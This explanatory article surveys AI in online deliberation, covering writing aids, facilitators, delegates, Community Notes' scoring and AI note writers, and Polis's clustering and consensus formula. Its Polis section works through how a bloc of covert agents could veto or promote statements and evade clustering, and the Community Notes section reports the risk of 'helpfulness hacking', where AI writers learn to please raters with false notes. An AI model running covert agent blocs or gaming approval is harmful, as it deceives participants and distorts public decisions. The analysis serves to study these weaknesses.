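# Language model agents in online public deliberation

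## What online deliberation is, and the parts AI can play in it

In online deliberation, people discuss a shared question over the internet, giving each other reasons before they, or someone acting for them, settle it. The question may concern a city budget, a draft law or a company's rules for its own software. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes good deliberation along four dimensions: rationality (people back their positions with arguments and evidence), interactivity (they listen and respond), equality (everyone has the same opportunity to take part) and civility. In structured online deliberation, tools give contributions a fixed form, such as a short statement, a vote or an argument attached to another argument, so that software can combine them into a group result.

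### What deliberation adds to a vote

Deliberative democracy is a tradition in political theory that bases a decision's legitimacy on the reasoning that led to it, whereas a vote or an opinion poll adds up people's existing preferences. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) includes the demanding condition that participants be genuinely open to changing their minds. Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, measures such changes. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, give it balanced briefing papers, small-group discussion and time with experts, and then ask the same questions again. The second poll estimates what the public would think if it had the time and the information. Participants don't have to reach agreement, but *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff,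 Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that they often shift their policy preferences significantly and come away knowing more.

Deliberation can also change the options themselves. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of the American system for allocating donor kidneys, which in the early 2000s was based on waiting time and expected years of life gained. Patients, doctors and advocates objected and argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation. The process took 20 years and produced a new ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups both praised.

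### Why it is hard to scale

Conversation works in small groups. *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts the ideal size of a facilitated group at 6 to 12 people. A thousand participants therefore need about a hundred groups, each with a room and a trained facilitator. Fishkin's centre ran just over 50 in-person deliberations between 1990 and 2017. Written deliberation needs no rooms, but participants can read only so much. France's 2019 national consultation gathered 1.9 million submissions online, far more than any participant could read. Behrendt and colleagues note that people on crowded platforms post duplicates of each other's ideas because they never see the originals.

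Fishkin describes the problem as a trilemma. A democratic process should count every voice equally, bring in as many people as possible, and have them think the issue through, and familiar institutions manage two of these at the cost of the other. Tessler and colleagues illustrate each pairing:

- Large-scale voting combines equality with mass participation. It does without deliberation, and a voter with one ballot among millions has little reason to study the question.
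- Online discussion forums combine participation with deliberation. They lose equality, because access is uneven and organised interests can dominate.
- A Deliberative Poll combines equality, through random selection, with deliberation. Nearly everyone else stays at home.

Random selection does not ensure equal participation in the discussion either. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that status and gender often badly unbalance speaking time in human groups. Moving the small groups online eases the trilemma somewhat. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Gelauff and colleagues built for Deliberative Polls, hosted more than 30,000 people in video discussions between 2018 and 2025, a large number for deliberation but small compared with a country's population.

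### Three kinds of tool

In a wiki survey, participants add statements for others to vote on. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, proposed that such a survey should accept as much or as little as each person wants to contribute, let respondents add items, and use earlier answers to decide what to show next. Their site, All Our Ideas, shows two ideas at a time and asks which is better. The New York City Mayor's Office used it from October 2010 to collect proposals for a greener city, starting with 25 of its own. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 new ideas, of which the office approved 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from the public. The public's ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more. The site's running score for an idea is 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins +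 losses + 2), so a new idea starts at 50. Under that formula, a person who responds a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a person who responds once. Salganik and Levy's slower statistical model avoids this, but a tool that accepts unlimited answers is plainly more exposed to manipulation once software can answer. Polis, the best-known wiki survey, shows one statement at a time for people to accept or reject, and groups participants who vote alike.

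Argument maps and debate forums collect reasons as well as votes. An argument map is a diagram or tree that shows which claims support or attack others. On Kialo, a debate site built this way, a discussion opens with a thesis, and participants attach pros and cons to it and then to each other's claims. This keeps each reply next to the point it answers, unlike an ordinary comment thread. But *Reason Against the Machine* (2021) cites research in which users needed heavy support from moderators to fit their ideas into the map, and took their normal conversation elsewhere. Looser forums such as Reddit are easier to use, but they rank posts by up-votes, which often go to funny posts, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Both designs still depend on people reading claims critically, so a claim with no rebuttal may be sound or may not have had a critical reader.

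In an open government consultation, a public body publishes a question or a draft and invites anyone to respond, mostly in free text. The respondents rarely discuss anything with each other, so this is deliberation only in a weak sense, but it is the form that feeds most directly into decisions. Most of the work falls to the officials who read the responses. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and according to the OECD, one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. Some bodies add a second round, as Cambridge did in 2024 when it turned residents' comments into five draft principles for the design of its northern neighbourhoods and then asked residents what they thought of the draft. However, fewer than one in three people in OECD countries think their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a consultation.

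### Language models, agents and the roles they can take

A large language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from very large collections of text and can use them to interpret and produce writing. A language model agent uses such a model to act over several steps, such as reading a discussion, posting and voting, without a person approving each one. A model that only summarises a thread when an official presses a button is not an agent. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe the public platform of that name, which they built. Each agent on the platform runs at an interval its user has set, looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it has enough information about the user, and writes an opinion in the user's name.

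Software of either sort can enter a deliberation in seven roles. Readers often cannot tell from a post's wording which role produced it. The same paragraph is a person's own if that person read a draft and chose to post it, a delegate's if an agent posted it while the person was asleep, and a covert participant's if it appears under the name of someone who does not exist.

| Role | Who speaks | Who can correct it | Whose name is on it |
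|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | A person, in words a model helped to choose | That person, before posting | The person's |
| Facilitator | Software, about the running of the discussion | The organisers | The platform's |
| Author of contributions | A model, adding statements or arguments | Organisers who screen them; participants who vote or reply | The platform's or the organiser's |
| AI mediator | A model, for the whole group | The participants, by critique and vote | The group's |
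| AI delegate | An agent, for one identified person | That person | That person's |
| Simulated participant | An agent playing an invented or modelled person | Only whoever runs the simulation | The character's |
| Covert participant | An agent, for a hidden operator | Only the operator | A false one |

Of the roles AI can play in deliberation, a writing aid leaves people the most control. In one experiment that Behrendt and colleagues review, pairs of people argued about gun control in a chat while an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested more courteous ways to phrase each message. The conversations improved and people felt better understood. Anthis and colleagues note that the participants' views on policy did not change.

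Facilitators manage the conversation and stay out of its content. The Stanford platform runs the speaking queue, keeps the group to its agenda and privately nudges quiet participants, sometimes by suggesting an argument the group has barely raised. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues report, researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This is good evidence that software can take over turn-taking without much changing the opinion shifts that organisers most want to measure. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a moderator's job, and Gelauff and colleagues concede that they have not reproduced the understanding people build over coffee and shared meals.

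When a model contributes ideas or statements, the safeguard is whatever check already applies to human contributions, such as the Mayor's Office in New York approving ideas before anyone voted on them, or participants voting down a weak statement. An AI mediator has a more delicate job, since it reads everyone's opinions and writes a statement meant to express their common ground. Tessler and colleagues distinguish mediation from facilitation and include participants' approval of the statement in its definition. Their example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them after participants critique them.

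Proposals for software delegates that would represent citizens date from at least 2005, before the technology made them practical. In 2019 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen has a digital twin to take part on their behalf. Low and colleagues distinguish delegates from simulated participants by whether the people represented can correct them. A delegate's user supplies the views and can inspect and change what the agent wrote, whereas the people behind a simulation, if there are any, cannot see or object to what their likeness has said. This matters a great deal if someone counts the output as public opinion, but little if the simulation is only used for testing. Anthis and colleagues, for example, used invented personas before they recruited real people, and warned that the personas were not forecasts of human behaviour.

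A covert participant is an agent that other participants, and the body that reads the results, take for an independent person. It may run on the same software as a delegate or a simulation. Using many of them is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the independent opinion of many people. The OECD already lists machine-written consultation responses among the things moderation tools have to catch.

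### How much of this is in use

The fullest recent survey is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, co-financed. It sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine kinds by the task the AI performs. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief on the same research, which has the same title and year, counts 15 cases of sense-making (sorting and summarising large amounts of text), nine of virtual assistance (mostly chatbots that explain a process) and eight of translation. The other six kinds have at most four cases each: transcription, moderation, facilitation, the drafting of information material, "simulation", and platforms such as Polis that are designed entirely to map opinion. "Simulation" here means pictures and scenarios of what a policy might do, such as a street without cars, not simulated people.

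Governments mostly use AI to read, explain and translate, and seldom to speak. Local governments lead adoption, which is mostly ad hoc or in pilots, and the OECD calls the use of agents in participation "very limited". The OECD's analysts found their cases by desk research and say that the findings do not generalise, so 15 out of 50 is a share of published examples, not of all use. Such a search would also miss covert use. Researchers have gone further than governments. By May 2026 Habermolt had accumulated 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations, and Anthis and colleagues put 746 people through a process in which an agent spoke for them. Most of them said they would rather take part themselves.

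### Three questions to ask of any tool

Low and colleagues describe deliberative systems along three dimensions: representation (how people's views enter the system), aggregation (how the system combines them) and revision (how the result changes when the views do). These dimensions apply equally to tools without AI, which makes it easier to see what AI changes.

In the New York wiki survey, participants chose between pairs of ideas and added new ones. A formula combined their choices into scores, which changed with each further vote. In a consultation, people respond in prose and an official summarizes the responses, so a respondent who finds the summary wrong has no remedy unless the government publishes a draft and asks again. Replacing the official with a language model makes the work much faster but doesn't improve the respondent's position. With a mediator, participants write opinions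 and their critiques guide the revision, so they still have to read, write and come back. Low and colleagues think this limits how far AI mediation can scale, because it speeds up the mediator's work but doesn't reduce the participants' work.

Delegation removes that limit but makes revision the difficult part. A Habermolt user can edit the agent's memory, its opinion or its ranking of proposed statements at any time, and the platform then recomputes the group's result. But the user was absent when the agent acted and may not know anything needs correcting. The platform therefore uses another language model to score each unreviewed action for the risk that it misrepresents the user, and sends the user a weekly email with the riskiest action at the top.

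## AI drafts that people accept, edit or vote down

A Habermolt user reviews an agent's opinion after the agent has posted it. Most tools that use AI to write for a public discussion work in the opposite order. The software produces text, and a person decides what happens to it. With a writing aid, that person is the one sending the message. With a facilitator, it is any participant who answers a question or ignores it. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, volunteers rate notes by writers they have never met. They know much less about what a note was meant to say than someone reviewing a draft of their own message, so more depends on how the platform combines the ratings.

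### Suggested wording

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, ran the gun-control experiment that Behrendt and colleagues review. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people and paired each with someone who disagreed with them about US gun regulation. In randomly selected pairs, one partner had the GPT-3 assistant. It intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then a message at every other turn, and offered three alternative wordings. These used three techniques from research on listening: repeating the other person's point back to them, acknowledging that they were entitled to their view, and being polite. The participant could send one of the alternatives, edit it, or send the original.

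The assistant made 2,742 suggestions, and people accepted about two-thirds of them. The accepted versions were more positive and contained more hedging and acknowledgement than the originals, but they covered the same topics in the same proportions. Besides feeling better understood, participants in the assisted chats were more willing afterwards to respect their opponents' views. The gain was clearest for the partner without the assistant, who received the reworded messages.

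Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the intended length. To estimate the effect of the full treatment, Argyle and colleagues compared long assisted chats with equally long unassisted ones. This comparison is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed in the chat. They tested that assumption and found support for it.

In that experiment the author had already written a message and could compare the alternatives with it. Approval offers less protection when the suggestion comes first and carries an opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards the assistant's side, although they could refuse every suggestion.

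People using an AI writing tool may have no way to tell whether it will calm an argument or harden it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment with suggested messages in group conversations. In one condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's opinion from a survey and told it to write a message that reinforced that opinion, "even if it is divisive". The model also wrote down its reasons for each suggestion, but participants never saw them. On screen, the tool looks much like the gun-control assistant, with a sentence ready to send. Its effect depends on a few lines of instructions from the organiser, so a public body that offers a writing aid could reasonably publish those instructions.

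### Facilitators that ask questions

A facilitator posts in the discussion under the platform's name, and no participant approves the text first. D-Agree, a text-based discussion platform, is the system researchers have tried most often. Its agent follows the Issue-Based Information System, a scheme that breaks a discussion into issues, ideas for dealing with them, and the pros and cons of each idea. The agent uses this structure to summarise the discussion, display it as a diagram and post messages that encourage people to add to it. For example, it could ask for the drawbacks of an idea that nobody has criticised.

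*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) reviews the trials, several of which took place in Afghanistan. One was on sustainability in Kabul, one ran across five cities, and one tested whether an agent could help women take part in online debates in a conservative setting. The researchers who ran the five-city trial judged the agent effective at helping people reach consensus, and later compared the Afghan results with those from Japan.

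Studies in this field often compare discussions with and without AI assistance. This design can show that some facilitation is better than none, which may be the comparison that matters for a city that can't hire trained facilitators, but not that software does as well as a person. Gelauff and colleagues report a Finnish trial that did include human moderators, though its software did not steer participants towards agreement.

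Dong argued that D-Agree's agents ignore who the participants are and that their messages sound unnatural, so people engage less. Dong and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 against the older method and found the language model more effective. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles built a chat system in which a language model acts much like an AI mediator. It reads everyone's answers to a question and proposes a consensus. If anyone rejects the proposal, it asks why and picks one of five strategies, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or suggesting a compromise, before trying again. Of the three models they tried, ChatGPT 4.0 needed the fewest rounds and produced the proposals closest to what participants thought.

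"Closest" here means cosine similarity, a standard way to compare texts. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, with a score of 1 if they point in the same direction. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles compared the final proposal with participants' *initial* positions. That is an odd target for deliberation, because a proposal that repeated participants' opening remarks would score higher than one that reflected how far their views had moved as they learned.

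Language models have made it easier to write a natural-sounding question, but a good facilitator also knows which question the group needs. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) lists systems that ask for clarification, slow down hasty decisions and prompt quiet members. Nearly all of them use only the text of the discussion. The 14 Wikipedia editors interviewed for the paper named 13 things they look for when making sense of a dispute, including who is speaking, how that person has behaved and which of the site's rules someone has broken. They said that AI summaries often missed the parts specific to their community. Missing these parts is less of a problem in a one-off consultation among strangers than in a group with a long history.

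Participants can easily ignore a bad question, but any question they answer takes up the group's time and displaces other questions, and they can't vote on whether it should.

### How Community Notes turns ratings into a score

Community Notes, on X, is by far the largest live test of what happens when AI writes contributions and people vote on them. It has the parts of a structured deliberation tool, but it is deliberation only in a thin sense, because raters don't discuss anything with each other. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly under the post once people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, which is called bridging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the original method and is named after the pilot that Twitter,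 as X was then called, launched in January 2021.

The algorithm codes the ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to predict each one:

predicted rating = mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The mean is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept measures how lenient a rater is. The two factors represent viewpoint. The software works them out from the ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics, but in practice left-leaning raters get negative factors and right-leaning raters get positive ones. The product of the rater's and the note's factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept is the approval that remains, and it is the note's score. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it describes a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers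 per row and column.

The software picks the numbers that best predict the ratings, subject to a penalty that grows as the numbers move away from zero. The penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). If only one side likes a note, the factors can explain the ratings with a small penalty, and the intercept stays low. If both sides like it, the software has to raise the intercept, because the product of the rater's and the note's factors can't be positive for both sides. X shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40. In the original version, an intercept of −0.08 or below meant rejection, and anything in between left the note undecided.

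Suppose two notes each have 18 "helpful" ratings and 2 "not helpful" ratings. Suppose also that the mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that each rater has a viewpoint factor of either +1 or −1.

| | "Helpful" from the +1 side | "Helpful" from the −1 side | Note factor | Note intercept | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.51 | 0.13 | No |
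| Note B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.41 | Yes |

For note A, the factor brings the prediction close to 1 for one side and close to 0 for the other, which leaves little for the intercept to explain. For note B, the factor doesn't help predict the ratings. Each of the 18 "helpful" ratings is 0.7 above expectation and each of the 2 "not helpful" ratings is 0.3 below, so the total is 18 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 12. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the intercept has the same effect as about nine extra ratings (8.97) that add nothing to the total, so the score is 12 / (20 + 8.97), or 0.41. This calculation holds the raters' numbers fixed, whereas X estimates everything together.

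A simple count would treat the two notes alike, because Twitter's earlier rule required 84% of ratings to be "helpful" and both notes have 90%. Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with matrix factorisation in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes picked by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes picked by the old rule. Republicans in particular found the new selection more helpful. The researchers also used this survey to choose their algorithm, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a separate survey in April 2022, the effect was about 26%, which is probably a more accurate estimate. Polis's group-informed consensus has the same goal, but Polis first sorts people into separate groups, while Community Notes places them along a continuous line.

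The nine phantom ratings can keep a well-liked note hidden if it has few ratings. With 10 ratings as favourable on average as note B's 20, a note would score 0.32 and stay hidden. It would need 18 such ratings to be shown. More approval can also lower a note's score. Suppose five centrist raters who call almost everything helpful, with an expected rating of 0.7, also rate note B "helpful". Each adds only 0.3 to the total but a whole rating to the count, so the score falls just below 0.40. Laprevotte points out this quirk in the real system.

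### AI joins as a writer

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for letting AI write notes while only humans rate them. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes, so it matters less who drafts them. Several of them worked for Community Notes. X adopted the plan and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, through an interface that lets outside programs fetch posts and submit notes. Raters can see that a note is AI-written.

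*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the programme, describes the entry test for AI writers. A new writer submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% must contain working links, an automatic classifier must pass at least 98% as free of abuse, and another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its record, calculated as notes shown minus notes rejected, divided by all its notes. A writer at 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20% may submit 500. Human writers average 1.4% by roughly the same measure, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day.

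AI's share of notes grew quickly. In the interface's early months, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to a Tow Center analysis published in the Columbia Journalism Review. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an account with the random name Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes between the start of September and mid-November, more than any other contributor. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. In June, the Community Writer, an AI writer that X's own team built and that runs several accounts, alone wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than it had a year earlier.

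Whether raters accept AI notes more often than human ones depends on which notes are compared. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined all 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed them twice as often as human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in later data. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and the human notes did better.

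| | Period | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Sept 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes, on any post |
| De and colleagues | Feb to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | All notes, on any post |
| Li and Bakker | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer and humans, on the same posts |

AI writers succeed twice as often as people partly because they pick from lists of posts that users have already flagged as doubtful. People write about whatever they come across, including posts that hardly anyone will see.

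Timing, however, puts AI notes at a disadvantage, because an AI writer has to wait for a post to be flagged. Where a post in Li and Bakker's data had both AI and human notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the phantom ratings put notes with fewer ratings at a disadvantage. To avoid this problem, Li and Bakker looked at people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of those comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. The person rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

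The AI notes had a small, uneven advantage over human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The smaller difference matters more because the system depends on approval from both sides.

Raters praised the AI notes' sources and found the notes less argumentative than human ones, but they complained more often that an AI note was not needed. In Li and Bakker's matched posts, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, against 25.7% for human notes. R Street Institute found the same weakness. Its examples include an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a joke.

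### When people can suggest edits

Since February 2026 X has also offered Collaborative Notes, which people and AI write together. When an established contributor flags a post, X's model Grok drafts a note. Others rate it and can suggest changes in their own words, and the software selects which suggestions to use in the next version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions up to early May.

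The suggestions improved the notes. Final versions scored better than first drafts, and notes revised more often gained more. The software acted on 37.7% of criticisms of a note's sources and 31.3% of editorial suggestions, but only 1.2% of value judgements. In just under 5% of all suggestions, people objected to AI writing notes at all, and these rarely led to changes either. About one suggestion in five concerned policy questions, such as whether the post needed a note, and AI writers are weakest on these.

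Even so, X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, a far smaller share than of notes written by AI alone or by people alone. Some of the gap may come from harder subjects, since three-quarters of the posts had no other note. The design also makes publication harder, because each accepted suggestion creates a new note that has to be rated again, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. The typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for a human note. Asking volunteers to edit as well as rate gave them more influence over each draft, but left less of their attention for the ratings that drafts needed to be published.

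### Too many notes for the raters

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could produce more notes than people could rate. Many notes were already getting too few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for X to show a note. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the score, and found that a third had ratings good enough that more like them would have let the note pass. These notes often stop getting ratings early, and 44% of the older ones received none from established raters after their first day.

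The AI writers have not obviously made this worse, because they use ratings efficiently. R Street Institute calculated that AI notes took 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings in June, partly because a program checks the ratings on each of its notes every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also means three people can get a note deleted before anyone else has seen it.

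R Street Institute also estimated that X could have shown about 6,200 more AI notes if people had given enough ratings to 7,040 that had too few. This assumes that those notes were as good as the ones people chose to rate. Contributors can skip notes they don't find useful, as Miller and colleagues observe, so the true number is probably lower.

Laprevotte proposes to change the publishing rule instead. X would show a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X had already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side, so a note backed by only one side would still fail. In a replay of ten months of data, the rule would have published three-quarters of the notes that X published, typically about an hour sooner, and another 35,945 that X did not. A sample of raters rated these additional notes about as highly as the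 notes that only X's system had published. The replay can't show how AI writers would adapt to the new rule once their quotas depended on it.

### Writing to please the raters

Li and colleagues wanted AI writers to learn from the ratings. They proposed a second model that would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a draft and calculate the note intercept it would probably earn, which would then serve as the reward in training. They also warned of "helpfulness hacking". If raters sometimes find false notes helpful, a writer trained on their approval will learn to write such notes.

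X trained one of the Community Writer's two writing models on what people had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. The program that deletes notes has access to how raters on each side of the viewpoint scale are voting. Human writers also care about ratings, but they can't test thousands of drafts against a model of how raters vote.

The evidence so far gives no sign that AI notes are less accurate than human ones, but it might not reveal a difference if there were one. Acceptance rates measure approval, which is what the training improves. The most reassuring accuracy figure that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines, comes from research published in 2024, before AI systems began writing notes. Li and Bakker used outside ratings to check the reputation of the websites that notes cited, and the AI notes'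 sources scored slightly better, but a reputable source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Independent fact-checks of a random sample of published AI notes, repeated as the models change, would test for helpfulness hacking directly.

Li and colleagues also worried that AI writers would settle on a bland style and avoid anything contentious. The Community Writer does skip posts where it expects a note to fail. But R Street Institute found no retreat from politics, as X showed 15.8% of AI-written political notes and 5.7% of human-written political notes.

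They also worried that people would stop writing notes. According to R Street Institute, the number of notes written by people held steady at 54,000 to 70,000 a month up to March 2026. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers were active for only the last four months of that year. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of the posts with a published note in June had notes only from AI, and took this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that no human writer had come across these posts.

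Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose from existing notes. In June 2026, the platform's own software wrote more than half of the notes the public saw.

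## Polis and machine-written statements, votes and summaries

On Polis, participants write the statements and vote on each other's. The non-profit Computational Democracy Project maintains the software, which dates from 2012. Anyone may copy and run it, so there is no complete list of its uses. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) found the records of 271 conversations and analysed 119 of them. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes. A typical participant voted for about four minutes and did not come back.

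### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser opens a conversation with a question and some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Statements are limited to 140 characters, and participants can agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so individuals cannot argue back and forth. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* what the software then does with the votes.

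1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells are empty, and the software fills each one with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second, independent direction that captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who voted alike. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so the software pushes them back out by a factor of √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp the number that person voted on.
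3. It sorts the points into opinion groups with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places a few centres on the map, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones. To stop the picture from flickering, a new number has to win four times in a row.
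4. It finds the statements typical of each group by dividing the rate of agreement inside the group by the rate outside it. If 80 of 100 members agree and 20 of 100 other people do, the ratio is about 3.9. The software also takes into account how likely such a difference is to arise by chance.

None of these steps depends on the text of the statements, so Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. This helped when vTaiwan, a consultation process set up by civic technologists in Taiwan, used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the seven-vote minimum, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. The participants formed two groups, one that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Wording made a large difference. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi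 drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

The map omits much of the variation in votes. In the Uber conversation, its two dimensions captured 28% of it, so two people placed close together could still disagree about many things. The number of groups is also less reliable than it looks. Gelauff found that Polis reported exactly two groups, the minimum the software allows, in three-quarters of conversations. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. The software starts each calculation from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. The published data do not record the intermediate steps, so an organiser who suspects that some accounts were fake can delete their votes and recalculate the groups, but cannot reconstruct what Polis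 would have reported without them.

### The consensus score and a bloc of agents

Polis uses the groups to look for common ground. A statement's group-informed consensus is a product with one term for each opinion group:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

As in the All Our Ideas score, the added 1 and 2 make each term start at one half. Because the software multiplies the terms, one low value reduces the whole score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is meant to protect minorities from large groups, since even a small group, if united, can keep a statement from scoring well when everyone else supports it. The formula gives the same protection to a bloc of fake accounts if the software classifies them as an opinion group.

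Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement, and 80 agree in the first group and 70 in the second. The score is 81/102 × 71/102, or about 0.55. An operator then adds 60 agents that all disagree. If they form a third group, the score is multiplied by 1/62 and drops to about 0.009. In a plain count, support would fall from 75% to 58%, which is still a majority.

A bloc that is large and distinct enough to form a group therefore holds a near-veto, and beyond that point its size hardly matters. Ten agents, if the software treated them as a group, would contribute a factor of 1/12 and lower the score to about 0.05. To change the ranking, the agents must oppose some statements and support the ones their operator prefers, because rejecting every statement would lower all the scores by the same factor.

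What happens to the score depends on where the clustering puts the agents:

| Where the 60 disagreeing agents end up | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 81/102 × 71/102 | 0.55 |
| In a third group of their own | 81/102 × 71/102 × 1/62 | 0.009 |
| In one of two groups, with all the people in the other | 151/202 × 1/62 | 0.012 |
| Inside the second human group | 81/102 × 71/162 | 0.35 |
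| Split evenly between the human groups | 81/132 × 71/132 | 0.33 |

The clustering would not separate agents that copied the second group's votes on everything except the target, because a single vote barely moves a point on the map. It would also miss agents that differed from people only on issues outside the map's two directions. In those cases the bloc still does damage, but roughly in proportion to its numbers. But the software's tendency to report two groups is a weak defence. Sixty accounts that vote identically on many statements make a very strong pattern, so the map's main direction could separate the agents from the people, as in the third row.

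Agents that blend in with a group can also promote a statement. If the 60 agents voted like the second group on other statements and agreed with the target statement, that group's term would rise to 131/162 and the score to 0.64. This raises the score most in the group that agrees least with the statement, because its term has the most room to rise.

Polis's designers wanted participation to be easy. By default, the software recognises a returning participant by a browser cookie, so one person who clears cookies can count as several. Organisers can require a login, but that only helps if the login keeps out false accounts.

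Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to basing the score on a single division of the participants. They also show that the product favours small groups. Suppose 100 people are divided into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve of a statement. If 60% of each group approve, the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). If all 30 members of the smaller group approve but only 30 of the larger group do, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not approve.

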